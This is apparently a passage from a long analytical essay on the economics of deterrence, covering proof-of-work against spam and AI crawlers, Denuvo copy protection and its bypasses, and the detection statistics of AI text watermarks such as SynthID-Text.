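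Liu and Camp simulated this with a filter that recognises 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest email. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email, about as long as Laurie and Clayton had said was needed to stop them. Honest senders spent an average of 52 seconds, slightly above the 50 that Liu and Camp set as the most they could bear. Shortening the penalty to ten emails lowered honest senders' average to about 41 seconds, with almost no benefit to spammers.

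The result depends heavily on how often the filter wrongly flags honest email. In a typical run of 113 honest emails, 99 take 10 seconds of computing each and 14 take 350, which gives the average of 52. If that rate were 5%, only 19 emails would take 10 seconds for every 14 that took 350, and the average would rise to 154 seconds. A newcomer would need more than 80 minutes of computing for his first 14 emails. Liu and Camp defend this by citing a finding by the security company CipherTrust that over 95% of email from previously unseen addresses was malicious. But an honest newcomer would still have to do that computing, and the owner of a hijacked computer would have to do as much computing as a spammer for each email he sent himself.

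A filter this accurate also makes the puzzle less necessary. In 2004 there were 47 billion spam emails a day. Deleting 99% of them would have left 470 million, a little under 2% of the volume of legitimate email, without anyone solving a puzzle. Liu and Camp have a stronger case when the filter is mediocre, because deleting only 60% of spam would have left people with far too much of it. They also simulated puzzles of 20 and 370 seconds with a filter that recognised 60% of spam, and spammers still spent an average of 348 seconds per email, because a single detection meant solving the longer puzzle for each of the next ten.

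*Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* (Gardner-Stephen, 2007) proposes a filter that doesn't use the sender's history. It would examine each email as it arrived and require an hour of computing if the email looked like spam. If the filter is right 99.9% of the time, sending a spam email takes about 1,000 times as much computing as sending an honest one, which takes 3.6 seconds on average. If it is right 95% of the time, the ratio falls to about 20. The paper calculates that ten million hijacked machines could then send 24 million spam emails a day, but at 24 emails per machine the correct figure is 240 million. That is still about half a per cent of the 2004 volume.

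A spammer could avoid solving any of these puzzles, though, by abandoning the emails that the filter stopped and delivering only the ones it missed, as he does when a filter deletes his mail. The puzzles mainly help honest people whose email the filter misjudges, who can still get it delivered by letting the computer work for an hour. As Gardner-Stephen points out, nobody would delete every message with a 5% chance of being spam, but it may be reasonable to delay them all. Similarly, an editor with an unreliable watermark detector could ask the writer for notes and drafts before rejecting a flagged article.

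Neither scheme caught on. Both need most of the world's mail systems to adopt them, and a provider that demands puzzles before others do loses legitimate mail. Liu acknowledged in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007) that proof-of-work was not effective in practice, and suggested that adoption well below 60% might be the reason. Email providers relied on filters instead, and later also authenticated the domain a message came from.

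### How little a spam email earned

Laurie and Clayton had to take their response rate from newspaper reports. In 2008, researchers measured one directly by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and changing the links in its spam to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites. One campaign in this experiment, which Roitzsch compared with a targeted attack, sent 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy over 26 days. It led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700 in total, or one for every 12 million emails. A response rate of 0.003% would have produced about 370 times as many.

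Receiving mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the emails, and spam filters hid most of those. About 10,500 people visited the shop, and 28 of them reached the purchase page.

A thousand of these emails earned less than one cent. Independent spammers charged almost eight cents to send a thousand, so hiring one for this campaign would have lost money. The researchers inferred that Storm's operators were probably selling the pills themselves. They had observed about 1.5% of the network and estimated that the whole of it might bring in $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam. Even so, the profit margin may have been thin enough for a new defence to hurt the business.

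These figures make the puzzle look much better than it did in 2004. A spammer paying $1 a day for each of his own computers would have had to send about 127,000 such emails a day from each one to break even. A puzzle of 0.7 seconds would have stopped him, with a headroom of over 500, partly because filters had already reduced what an email was worth, so a much shorter puzzle could remove the remaining profit. But Storm's operators used hijacked computers, so the puzzle would only have limited how many emails they could send. The researchers also warned against applying the response rate from one campaign to others.

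Another way to make spam unprofitable was to interfere with the sales. Researchers bought goods advertised in spam and traced who handled the payments. Virus Bulletin reported in *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) that nearly all the purchases that went through were delivered, and that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

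Spammers could easily replace everything they used except their banks. A web address cost as little as a dollar, and thousands of companies would host a website. But opening a merchant account at a new bank took days or weeks, and few banks would take such customers. The researchers therefore suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could keep a list of those banks up to date with a modest number of test purchases, probably faster than spammers could find new banks. When the researchers bought from the same sellers over the next four months, many of the sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

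Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before. Closing them was also legally difficult, because selling the goods wasn't clearly illegal in the countries where the banks operated. But a payment block has a great advantage over a puzzle, because it doesn't affect ordinary people who send 500 emails a day and sell nothing through those banks. Someone who wants to stop fake reviews could look for a similar weak point in how the reviewers get paid, even if the text's watermark is easy to remove.

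### CAPTCHAs and the price of human attention

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people are supposed to find easy and computers hard, such as reading distorted letters. Solving one takes human attention rather than computing time, so a spammer with a million hijacked computers gains nothing from their processors, but he can hire people to solve the puzzles.

If a worker earns $1 an hour and takes ten seconds per CAPTCHA, a thousand solutions cost $2.78 in wages. Storm's pharmacy campaign earned less than a cent per thousand emails, so a CAPTCHA on every email would have cost far more than the emails earned. But a website might require one only when someone opens an account. If the account sends 10,000 messages before the website closes it, the CAPTCHA costs less than 4% of what those messages would earn at Storm's rate. The protection therefore depends at least as much on how quickly the website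 closes abusive accounts as on how difficult the puzzle is.

If an AI model can solve the puzzle, an attacker pays to run the model instead of paying a worker. Designers can respond with harder puzzles, but once software is as good at the task as the website's least capable visitors, any puzzle hard enough to stop the software also shuts out those visitors.

### Puzzles for web crawlers

Proof-of-work returned in January 2025 as a defence against AI companies' crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. In *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, Iaso describes being tired of crawlers that overwhelmed a server holding software projects. Most of them ignored robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone. Iaso's program, Anubis, makes each new visitor's browser solve a puzzle before it can reach the website. 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the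 Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* reported almost 200,000 downloads and users including UNESCO and the GNOME and FFmpeg software projects.

Anubis works much like the version of hashcash that Back designed for live connections, in which the server sets the puzzle so that nobody can prepare answers in advance. The browser searches for a hash that begins with d zeros, which takes 16ᵈ tries on average, or 65,536 if d is 4 (Zakaria, 2026). It then receives a token that lets it load further pages for a limited time.

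The cost to a crawler depends largely on whether it keeps the token. Critics circulated a calculation for a crawler that does, and so has to solve only one puzzle for each of 11,508 websites that used Anubis. At about two million hashes a second, it could solve them all in six minutes, for practically no money. Defenders of Anubis replied that most crawlers don't keep tokens. Symbiote, a forum commenter, estimated that obtaining 500,000 tokens would take up to 138 hours of processor time, which would cost $2 to $3 for one website and around $30,000 for all 11,508.

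The two estimates also assume different speeds, which work out to about one token a second for Symbiote and 32 for the critics. Scrappey, which sells scraping services, says a purpose-built solver is far quicker than the JavaScript that runs in an ordinary visitor's browser. At the critics' speed, Symbiote's 500,000 tokens would cost about eight cents, and the total for all Anubis websites would be around $900.

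Dwork and Naor had ruled out puzzles that take less work each when solved in bulk. A reusable token gives crawlers the same saving, because a crawler can solve one puzzle and use the token for many pages. A website could demand a new solution for every page, but then its readers would also have to wait every time.

The difference in volume between crawlers and people is much greater on websites than in email. A crawler that copies 500,000 pages of a website requests 10,000 times as many as a reader who opens 50. But computing is so cheap that even this difference isn't enough to make the puzzles deter crawlers. Suppose the puzzle takes one second and copying the whole website costs a crawler $2.50. Raising that to $2,500, which a large AI company could still easily afford, would require a puzzle a thousand times harder, and a reader would wait almost 17 minutes for the first page.

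In a discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, one commenter argued that proof-of-work suits other problems better. Someone guessing passwords has to solve puzzles for millions of wrong guesses to find a right one, and spam is profitable only because each attempt costs almost nothing. But nearly every puzzle a crawler solves gets it a page it wanted. Symbiote thinks the puzzles may still be enough if they make obeying a website's limits cheaper than getting around them, but concedes that Anubis would be useless against crawlers on hijacked computers that can solve the puzzles, because their operators don't pay for the processors. Laurie and Clayton had raised the same problem with spam 20 years earlier.

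Still, Anubis had a large effect at first. Its developer reported that the load on one website's server fell so sharply that the operators thought they had accidentally taken the site offline. jmason.ie's *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* (2025) gives a likely reason: the most common AI crawlers couldn't run JavaScript, and many of the others lacked the modern features that Anubis requires. These crawlers would have failed however little computation the puzzle required, because nobody had written the software they needed. Writing that software falls under F in the cost formula, which a crawler's developer incurs only once, rather than under w.

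A reader's browser must solve a puzzle every time it arrives without a valid token. In *Anubis*, Ormandy sympathizes with the project because aggressive crawlers have troubled his own tiny server, but he complains that Anubis blocked his access to the Linux kernel's websites. Zakaria calls it a regressive tax, easy for AI to get around but still a burden on people. Someone with an old phone waits longest, while a crawler's operator can use fast machines and efficient code.

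According to Scrappey, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported in August 2025 that many AI crawlers had begun solving Anubis's puzzles. Codeberg still considered Anubis worthwhile because it had kept out most of the scraping for several months.

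## Copy protection that buys time

Companies that sell music, films and games have long settled for temporary protection, like the protection Codeberg got from Anubis. They use digital rights management (DRM), software meant to stop people from copying or using a work they haven't paid for, and expect somebody to break it eventually. But many works earn most of their money soon after release, so a delay can be worth paying for.

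People have been breaking DRM for decades, and one economist has estimated what each week of delay before a break is worth. DRM isn't itself a provenance control.

### Safes and speed bumps

In 2004, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten attended a conference on "speed bump" DRM and found that its supporters disagreed about what the term meant. In Princeton CITP's *What is a Speedbump?*, he writes that some wanted to keep a new work off file-sharing networks for perhaps three months while it sold at a premium price. Felten thought they were trying to build a safe rather than a speed bump. Even the best office safes delay a skilled safecracker only for hours, and people broke most DRM systems of the time within hours or days. Copies also leaked during production.

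A real speed bump lets a determined driver through but makes one route less convenient than another. Music companies could similarly discourage file sharing by putting fake files on the networks, so that users had to download several copies to get a real one, and by sending frightening warnings to people who offered songs. Felten thought such measures could make a significant difference if there was also an attractive legal way to get the music.

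Suppose a song costs $1 in a legal shop, each illegal download takes three minutes, and four out of five copies on the network are fakes. Finding a real one takes five downloads on average, or 15 minutes. For somebody who values his time at $6 an hour, those 15 minutes are worth $1.50, so he would do better to buy the song. One of Felten's readers pointed out that many of the people copying music were teenagers and students, who had no cash and lots of free time. If they valued their time at $2 an hour, the 15 minutes would be worth only 50 cents to them, and they would go on copying.

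Disclosure is the counterpart of the legal shop for AI-written text. If a magazine accepts AI-assisted articles that disclose it in a note, a watermark only has to make hiding the AI's part more trouble than adding the note. The trouble has to outweigh the writer's whole fee if the magazine rejects all AI-assisted articles.

Stopgaps are security measures that will fail in the long run but may do some good while the adversary works out a response. Security engineers usually advise against them. In Princeton CITP's *Stopgap Security*, Felten argues that sometimes nothing better exists and gives three rules for choosing among stopgaps.

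1. Compare the cost of a stopgap over its whole life with its value. Avoid anything that is expensive or slow to introduce, or that future devices will have to support after it has stopped working.
2. Expect one response to defeat a whole family of measures. If an adversary learns to copy data after the recipient has decrypted it, changing the encryption won't help. Use different tactics instead of variations on one.
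3. Don't pay much for extra resistance to direct attack, because the adversary will probably go around the measure.

A text watermark does well on the first rule, since an AI company can switch it off with a software update. Signed records do worse because camera makers build the signing into devices that people keep for years. Changing a watermark's key every month to prevent removal does poorly on the second rule, because rewording removes the watermark whatever the key is. The copywriter who avoided Claude's watermark by using an unmarked model is an example of the third rule.

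### One break for everyone

Felten's doubts about building a safe rested on an argument that Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft had made in 2002. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends. It assumed that some users of any widely distributed work will obtain it in a form they can copy, that people will copy a work if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link those people to each other.

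If all three hold, one skilled person's success is enough for everybody, because other users need to know only where to find the copy. This is roughly the reverse of Florêncio and Herley's account of bank fraud, in which careful customers protected careless ones by making the attack unprofitable.

Biddle and colleagues call a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if what someone learns from breaking one copy can be used to break all the others. DVD encryption was weak in this way. The code that defeated it spread across websites and appeared on T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools.

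Sharing a break divides the fixed cost F in the cost formula among a growing number of users, n. Suppose a cracker (someone who breaks copy protection) needs 300 hours to open a $60 game, and his time is worth $100 an hour. The table shows what each user would pay if they split the cost equally, and what happens if the publisher doubles the work.

| People who share the break | 300 hours of work | 600 hours of work |
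|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| 100 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | $30 | $60 |
| 100,000 | $0.30 | $0.60 |

If stronger protection adds $30,000 to the cost of cracking a program, and 100,000 people use the cracked copy, the added cost is 30 cents per user. Most users don't pay even that, because crackers often give their work away.

The row for 100 people shows why the speed of sharing matters. A hundred friends sharing only among themselves would have to pay $300 each to copy a $60 game, so they would buy it instead. Biddle and colleagues therefore expected even weak DRM to be highly effective if people shared only within small isolated groups, and even sophisticated DRM to fail if copies reached everyone instantly.

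Copyright owners can therefore also reduce n. Courts could restrict Napster, an early music-sharing service, because it kept a central index of its users' files. Gnutella, a file-sharing network, had no such index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, so lawyers had a manageable number of people to pursue. Satellite television companies changed their decryption keys every few seconds, so a leaked key was useless unless people could pass it on faster than that or had recorded the encrypted broadcast.

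Biddle and colleagues also thought stronger protection might reduce sales. A song sold with DRM is less useful than an unprotected or pirated copy, because DRM limits what the buyer can do with it. They concluded that a seller would probably make more money without protection and should compete on convenience and price.

Their conclusion depends on the pirated copy being available when the customer wants to buy. The 300 hours of work cost each user only 30 cents, but if one cracker does the work at 50 hours a week, all 100,000 users wait six weeks. Doubling the work makes them wait twelve weeks. Each user's loss from delay, d, stays the same however many people share the break.

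### What a week of delay is worth

The best estimate of that value comes from a study of Denuvo, a protection system that publishers have added to PC games since 2014. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise online's *Games*. Crackers broke the protection on some games soon after release, on some much later and on some not at all.

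To compare these games fairly, Volckmann had to rule out that crackers chose games that would have sold differently anyway. He looked for features that predicted an early crack and found none. More expensive or better-rated games weren't cracked sooner. He therefore treated the timing of cracks as random and used it to estimate what each game would have earned if nobody had cracked it.

Publishers rarely release sales figures, so he estimated changes in sales from other data. He combined the number of new Steam reviews with the average number of active players, using player counts only for single-player games, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. On this measure, a game lost about 19% of its revenue each week that a crack was available.

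WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports total revenue losses of about 20% for a game cracked in the first week, 5% for one cracked after six weeks and almost nothing for one cracked after twelve.

These numbers fit together. If a crack takes about a fifth of the revenue still to come, a crack at six weeks can cost 5% of the total only if about a quarter of the revenue is still to come at that point. A simple curve that roughly reproduces Volckmann's results is

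L = 20% × (1/2)^(t/3)

where t is the number of weeks between release and the crack, and L is the share of total revenue lost. The loss halves every three weeks, to 5% at six weeks and just over 1% at twelve.

For a game that would have earned $50 million without piracy, protection that lasts three weeks saves $5 million on this curve. The next three weeks save another $2.5 million. Protection that lasts beyond week twelve can save only about $600,000 more. In the earlier example, the publisher who doubled the cracker's work from six weeks to twelve would keep almost $2 million more, although the pirates' share of the fixed cost rose by only 30 cents.

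Volckmann estimated that Denuvo protected an average of 15% of total revenue across all the games, with a median of 20%, according to TweakTown's *Piracy can reduce sales revenues by 20%*. The median equals the full loss from an early crack because Denuvo usually went uncracked for at least twelve weeks.

The method has several weaknesses. Reviews and player counts may not follow sales closely. If news of a crack prompts angry owners to write reviews about Denuvo, the measure will rise even though nobody has bought another copy. The timing of cracks may also be less random than it looks, because a sample of only 86 games could hide a moderate pattern, and crackers may choose games for reasons that Volckmann couldn't measure.

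Another limitation is that every game in the sample had Denuvo. The study compares cracked games with uncracked ones, so it can't show how many customers the protection drove away. If Denuvo drives away 5% of buyers, a publisher gains about 15% from it when the game stays uncracked and loses 5% when the game is cracked on the first day.

### What paying customers lose

Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* lists some reasons customers dislike Denuvo. It limits how many computers they can activate a game on, and it has to contact a server from time to time. If the company shuts that server down, many single-player games may stop working for people who paid for them. Players also complain of stuttering and lower frame rates. Denuvo denies that its software slows games down.

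Pirates can escape these problems. In informal tests reported by Outlook Respawn, players found that a cracked copy of Resident Evil Requiem ran more smoothly than the one on sale. If they are right, people who used the crack got a better game than customers did, so q, the quality loss in the cost formula, was negative for them. Biddle and colleagues had predicted that music pirates would also get a better product than customers.

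Some customers may punish publishers for using copy protection. RSM's *Studie* describes a Rotterdam School of Management study suggesting that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than games without it. Ratings are weaker evidence than sales, because a player can pay full price and still leave a bad rating.

Publishers and customers have different interests in copy protection. As a rough example, suppose a $60 game would sell a million copies if its protection held, and 800,000 if it were cracked on the first day. The protection would earn the publisher $12 million. If it also caused each of the million customers $2 worth of annoyance, they would lose $2 million in total, which the publisher could ignore unless they stopped buying. After twelve weeks the publisher's benefit is almost gone, but customers still have to put up with the checks.

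Volckmann therefore saw little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. Removing it would also follow Felten's advice to choose stopgaps that can be completely withdrawn. Publishers have removed it from games such as Monster Hunter World and NieR: Automata, but KitGuru reports that most publishers who remove it wait around a year. Denuvo charges by the month or by the activation, according to some reports, so publishers may have a financial reason to remove it sooner.

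### From waiting to taking risks

Denuvo's protection has lasted for widely varying periods. Crackers needed about a month to defeat the first version in 2014. An upgrade then kept them out for about a year and a half, until 2017, when they were again cracking games on release day. Further changes slowed them to weeks or months per game, but they caught up again in 2019. Between 2020 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, apparently only two people were still cracking new versions, and most games remained uncracked. Denuvo mainly made would-be pirates wait, and often no crack appeared.

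In December 2025, a group called MKDev published a way to bypass Denuvo without removing it. Others adapted the method to more games, and in early 2026 pirates could play Resident Evil Requiem and Crimson Desert within hours of release. They could play Pragmata before it went on sale, according to Galaxus. These games lost the protected launch period that had justified buying Denuvo.

The pirates no longer had to wait, but they took on a risk. To use a bypass, they had to switch off Windows security features and give software written by strangers complete control of their computers. Even if those strangers were honest, criminals might exploit a mistake in the software.

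Suppose a bypass carries a 2% chance of an infection that costs $1,000 to fix. The average cost of using it is $20, which many people would accept to get a $70 game for free. For someone who keeps client records on the same machine and could lose $10,000, the average is $200, so he should buy the game. These figures are invented, but Outlook Respawn found that players did divide this way, with many comfortable using bypasses from well-known piracy sites and others staying away.

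The bypasses also created risks for people who had nothing to do with piracy. The developers told users to turn the security features back on after playing, but Tom's Hardware expected few to bother and warned that hundreds of thousands of computers could end up undefended if the bypasses became popular. Criminals who took over these computers could use them to send spam or attack others.

The bypass soon became less risky for pirates. Its first version required such drastic changes to Windows that the best-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry it. They agreed to carry it after the developers removed the worst of these requirements, though they still labelled the games clearly.

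In March 2026, Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, confirmed it was working on a countermeasure. It did not say what this would be or when it would arrive, but it promised not to intrude further on players' computers. That promise limited its options. One of the people releasing bypasses argued that Denuvo could never detect them properly because it runs like an ordinary program. A well-known distributor of pirated games suggested that Irdeto might make games renew their licences every day. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* points out that daily checks would be a nuisance for honest players and might not stop the bypasses.

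Meanwhile, an anonymous cracker called voices38 was producing cracks of the older type, which remove Denuvo's checks from the game and don't require players to switch off Windows security. One for Resident Evil Requiem appeared within weeks of the game's launch. Pirates could now choose between playing immediately at some risk and waiting a little for a safer copy. Few people could make the safer copies, but voices38 got faster over the summer and released five in one day in September.

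### Suing the supplier

On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued the game cracker voices38 in a federal court in California. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, reports that the complaint covers 26 games and is, as far as he knows, the company's first lawsuit against a cracker in an American court. Denuvo is suing under a law against bypassing digital locks, because it doesn't own the games and so can't sue for copyright infringement. That law applies only to locks that legally count as effective.

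The company wants damages and an order forbidding voices38 to bypass its protection in any past, present or future game. It didn't know who voices38 was, but it had a Discord user ID, a Reddit account and seven Steam profiles. It hoped payment details would reveal a name, since a cracker normally has to buy a game before cracking it. voices38 replied on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal", according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026).

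The lawsuit didn't make it harder to use cracks that were already online. It raised pS, the expected penalty, for the few people who supply them. A supplier bears that risk alone, even though thousands of users benefit, and he may earn little or nothing from his work. Even a modest chance of a ruinous judgment can therefore make him stop.

DenuvOwO, a group that had released bypasses for more than 60 games, did stop less than two weeks later, although Denuvo hadn't named it in the lawsuit. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, reports that it disbanded after news of the case spread, apparently because its members didn't want to take the risk. He also quotes a forum user who suspected that each bypass contained the source code, in which case somebody else could continue the work without much difficulty. If so, the closure removed a supplier but left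 F low for any successor.

Finding voices38 was harder. Valve, which runs Steam, and Reddit would not hand over user data without a legal order, and Discord didn't answer, so Denuvo asked the court for subpoenas. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions* reports that the request also showed Denuvo had traced some of the cracker's cryptocurrency transactions. The court approved the subpoenas, but they didn't identify anyone. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* reports that, according to Denuvo, somebody deleted one of the Steam accounts on the day of the court's decision. The company has asked for 90 more days to pursue email providers, internet providers and other leads.

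So the threat of punishment deterred a group that Denuvo hadn't sued but has so far failed to deter the person it did sue. Deterrence depended on each supplier's estimate of p. The members of DenuvOwO may have known they had been careless about hiding their identities, or been more easily frightened.

### Which provenance marks can benefit from delay

New games suited this kind of protection because they earned most of their money within weeks. Each game also needed a separate crack at first, so a publisher got a new period of protection with every release. Then bypasses arrived that crackers could reuse from one game to the next, and the delay shrank from months to hours.

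A company puts the same kind of watermark into all the text its AI model writes, so a way of rewording that removes it from one essay will also remove it from the next. The watermark therefore delays evasion only once, starting the day the company introduces it. Ready-made tools for removing Claude's watermark appeared almost immediately.

Delay can still be useful when a false claim about a picture's origin must be believed quickly to work. After an explosion, editors may have an hour to decide whether a photograph is real. If a specialist needs three weeks to forge a convincing signed record, he will finish after they have decided. He can meet the deadline only if he prepared beforehand, for instance by obtaining a key that lets him sign any picture. A camera record can then fail in the same way as Denuvo, because one early success lets him forge records for every later event.

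Evaders also have more time to prepare when they know the date of an event in advance, as they do with an election but not with an earthquake. Someone who wants to release a faked recording two days before the vote has months to find a tool that leaves no mark. A control that delays him by three weeks makes no difference unless he starts late. Delaying the recording's spread for two days while journalists check it may be more useful, because the forger can't make up that time by starting earlier.

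For other content, the origin matters for years. A court may examine a document long after someone wrote it, and a university may investigate a thesis after awarding the degree. Companies that train AI models may want to exclude machine-written text from ten-year-old material. A mark that resists removal for three months is of little use here if the evader can wait that long before submitting the document.

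Time can also work against the evader, though this rarely happens with games. A pirate knows a crack works as soon as the game runs, and then he has what he wanted. Someone who removes a watermark from a thesis needs the thesis to pass every later test. Biddle and colleagues noticed a similar uncertainty with fingerprints, hidden marks that identify the buyer of a particular copy. People who don't know which marking scheme the seller used can't be sure they have removed the mark.

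The university can exploit this by keeping the original submission, which the student can't reword after the deadline, and testing it again when a better detector comes out. The AI company would have to keep its old keys, which costs very little.

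## Text watermarks and the cost of rewriting

A student who rewords a thesis to remove a watermark can't see the mark, so he has to guess how much rewording is enough. The detector's score depends on how many of the model's words he keeps and how much choice the model had in picking them, so the same proportion of rewording can be plenty for a paragraph but far too little for a chapter.

### How a model marks its words

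A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one at random. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with invented odds for a sentence from Anthropic about cold weather, with a 55% chance of "overcast" and smaller chances of "grey" and even "sugary". A watermark changes how the model draws from these probabilities.

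A well-known scheme from 2023 uses a secret key and the preceding few words to split the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest. The split changes at every position. The model then makes the favoured words slightly more likely, so marked text contains more of them than would be expected by chance.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic adapted for Claude, chooses each word through a tournament. The model draws several candidates using its ordinary probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once. The watermarking key and the preceding words give each candidate a pseudorandom number called a g-value. The tournament pairs the candidates, the one with the higher g-value in each pair advances, and the model writes the final winner.

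The smallest possible tournament is a single match between two draws, with g-values of 0 or 1. If "overcast" has a 60% chance and "grey" 40%, the two draws are the same word 52% of the time, and the key makes no difference. The other 48% of the time, the word with the higher g-value wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. The key is as likely to give the higher g-value to "grey" as to "overcast", so over many sentences the odds remain 60 to 40. But the winning word has a g-value of 1 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% in unmarked text.

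For this one-match tournament, the share of winners with a g-value of 1 is

1/2 + D/4

where D is the chance that the two draws differ. If the model is 98% sure of one word and gives another the remaining 2%, D is about 4% and the share is only 51%. The mark is almost absent because the key has almost nothing to decide. More rounds make the signal stronger.

Each answer keeps its normal odds in this setting, which Nemecek and colleagues call distortion-free. But if the key never changes, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike. Another SynthID-Text setting changes the odds, as the 2023 scheme does, to produce a stronger signal.

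### The detector's score

Suppose the key favours half of all words, and a detector finds 120 favoured words in a passage of 200. An unmarked passage would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 120 is 2.83 standard deviations too many. The general formula, as Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, write it, is

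z = (H − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

where H is the number of favoured words found, n the number of words checked, and γ the share that chance alone would produce. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 300 would score 2.83 or more. SynthID-Text's basic detector averages g-values instead of counting favoured words, but its score depends on length in much the same way.

Suppose a writer changes enough of the wording to halve the excess, from 20 favoured words to 10. The score falls to 1.41, a score that about one in eleven unmarked passages would reach. At this weaker rate, the detector needs 800 words to get back to 2.83, four times as many as before. This is because the excess grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random variation grows with the square root of the length.

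| Passage | Favoured words | Score | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, untouched | 120 | 2.83 | 70% |
| 200 words, excess halved | 110 | 1.41 | 18% |
| 800 words, untouched | 480 | 5.66 | Over 99% |
| 800 words, excess halved | 440 | 2.83 | 69% |

The last column assumes that 1% of unmarked passages exceed the threshold and that the count varies by chance around the figure in the table.

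Long texts therefore need more rewriting, and it has to be more thorough. To lower the chance of detection to 5%, the writer has to remove about 76% of the excess from a 200-word passage, but 95% from a 5,000-word one. In the cost formula, w rises somewhat faster than the length of the text.

The same arithmetic should reassure people who use Claude only to proofread. If somebody writes 400 words and Claude replaces 20 of them, only those 20 can carry the mark. At the rate in the example, they add two favoured words to the 200 expected by chance, which gives a score of 0.2.

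A short passage can be weak evidence of a watermark even when most of its word choices match the watermark key. In Every's illustration, a 55-word paragraph has eight places where another word would have worked as well. Seven of the eight match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in the unmarked version. But if each place has an even chance of matching, about one in 28 unmarked paragraphs would also match in at least seven places.

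### What Nemecek and colleagues measured

Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text, in its distortion-free setting, on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems. For every task they generated watermarked output, unwatermarked output from the same random seed (the number that starts the random draws), and unwatermarked output from a different seed. Comparing the two unwatermarked outputs shows how much ordinary answers differ, and the watermark's effect is a concern only if it exceeds that difference.

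On prose, the watermark had no more effect than changing the random seed. It lowered perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for another model to predict, by 0.3% on both models, while changing the seed on Llama raised it by 1.5%. An AI judge compared the answers without being told which were watermarked. It rated most pairs as ties, and the watermarked answers had overall win rates of 50.1% and 51.5%.

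The loudest complaints in August were about code. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unwatermarked ones. On Llama, the pass rate was lower with the watermark, at 60.7% compared with 63.8% without it. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences of up to five percentage points as equivalent, and the margin of error on Llama's result extends just past that limit.

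The watermark was much less useful on code than on prose. The detector scored a randomly chosen watermarked item above an unmarked one 78% and 82% of the time on prose, but only 55% and 57% of the time on code, where chance would give 50%. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

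The detection rate on prose rose from 39% at 200 tokens to between 56% and 59% at 400, below the roughly 72% predicted by the square-root rule. This is probably because passages differ in how much choice they gave the model. Doubling the length of a passage full of names and dates adds little watermark signal, so some texts stay hard to detect even when fairly long.

### Where evasion costs nothing

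A short program written by a watermarked model will usually pass the detector unedited. The person submitting it spends no effort or time and loses no quality, and the detector hardly affects their chance of getting caught. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats from generative AI, describes predictable text such as code and factual answers as "fundamentally unwatermarkable". In Anthropic's example, a sentence that begins "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" can only continue with "Mathematica", so there is no choice of words that could carry a watermark.

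Evading detection is nearly as easy with short prose. If the score falls with the square root of the length, the detector that caught 39% of 200-token passages would catch only about 10% of 50-token passages, which are about as long as a one-paragraph product review or a social media post.

A platform can detect watermarks in short posts more reliably by testing several posts together. Twenty reviews of 50 tokens each make 1,000 tokens, and by the same rule the detector would catch such a batch almost every time. This works only if the platform knows which reviews belong together, so a firm that plants fake reviews has to spread them over many accounts to avoid detection, which takes extra effort. A student who hands in one short answer doesn't have to do this.

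Low detection rates on short prose partly result from how the watermark is designed. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a watermark that makes favoured words more likely, and it did far better. With a threshold meant to flag one unmarked text in 100,000, the detector caught 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens and flagged six of a million unmarked texts. If the key favours half the vocabulary, that detection rate would require passages in which almost three-quarters of the words are favoured. Rewriting that halved the excess over one-half would still leave a score of about 3.3, enough for detection at a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts but not at the stricter one.

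A provider can make watermarks hard to remove from short passages if it accepts a change in the model's output probabilities. Luan and colleagues report competitive text quality, but a company whose customers cancel subscriptions over even an imperceptible watermark may want to tell them that the probabilities are unchanged. Paraphrasing also substantially weakened every scheme the researchers tested, including their own.

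### The systems people actually use

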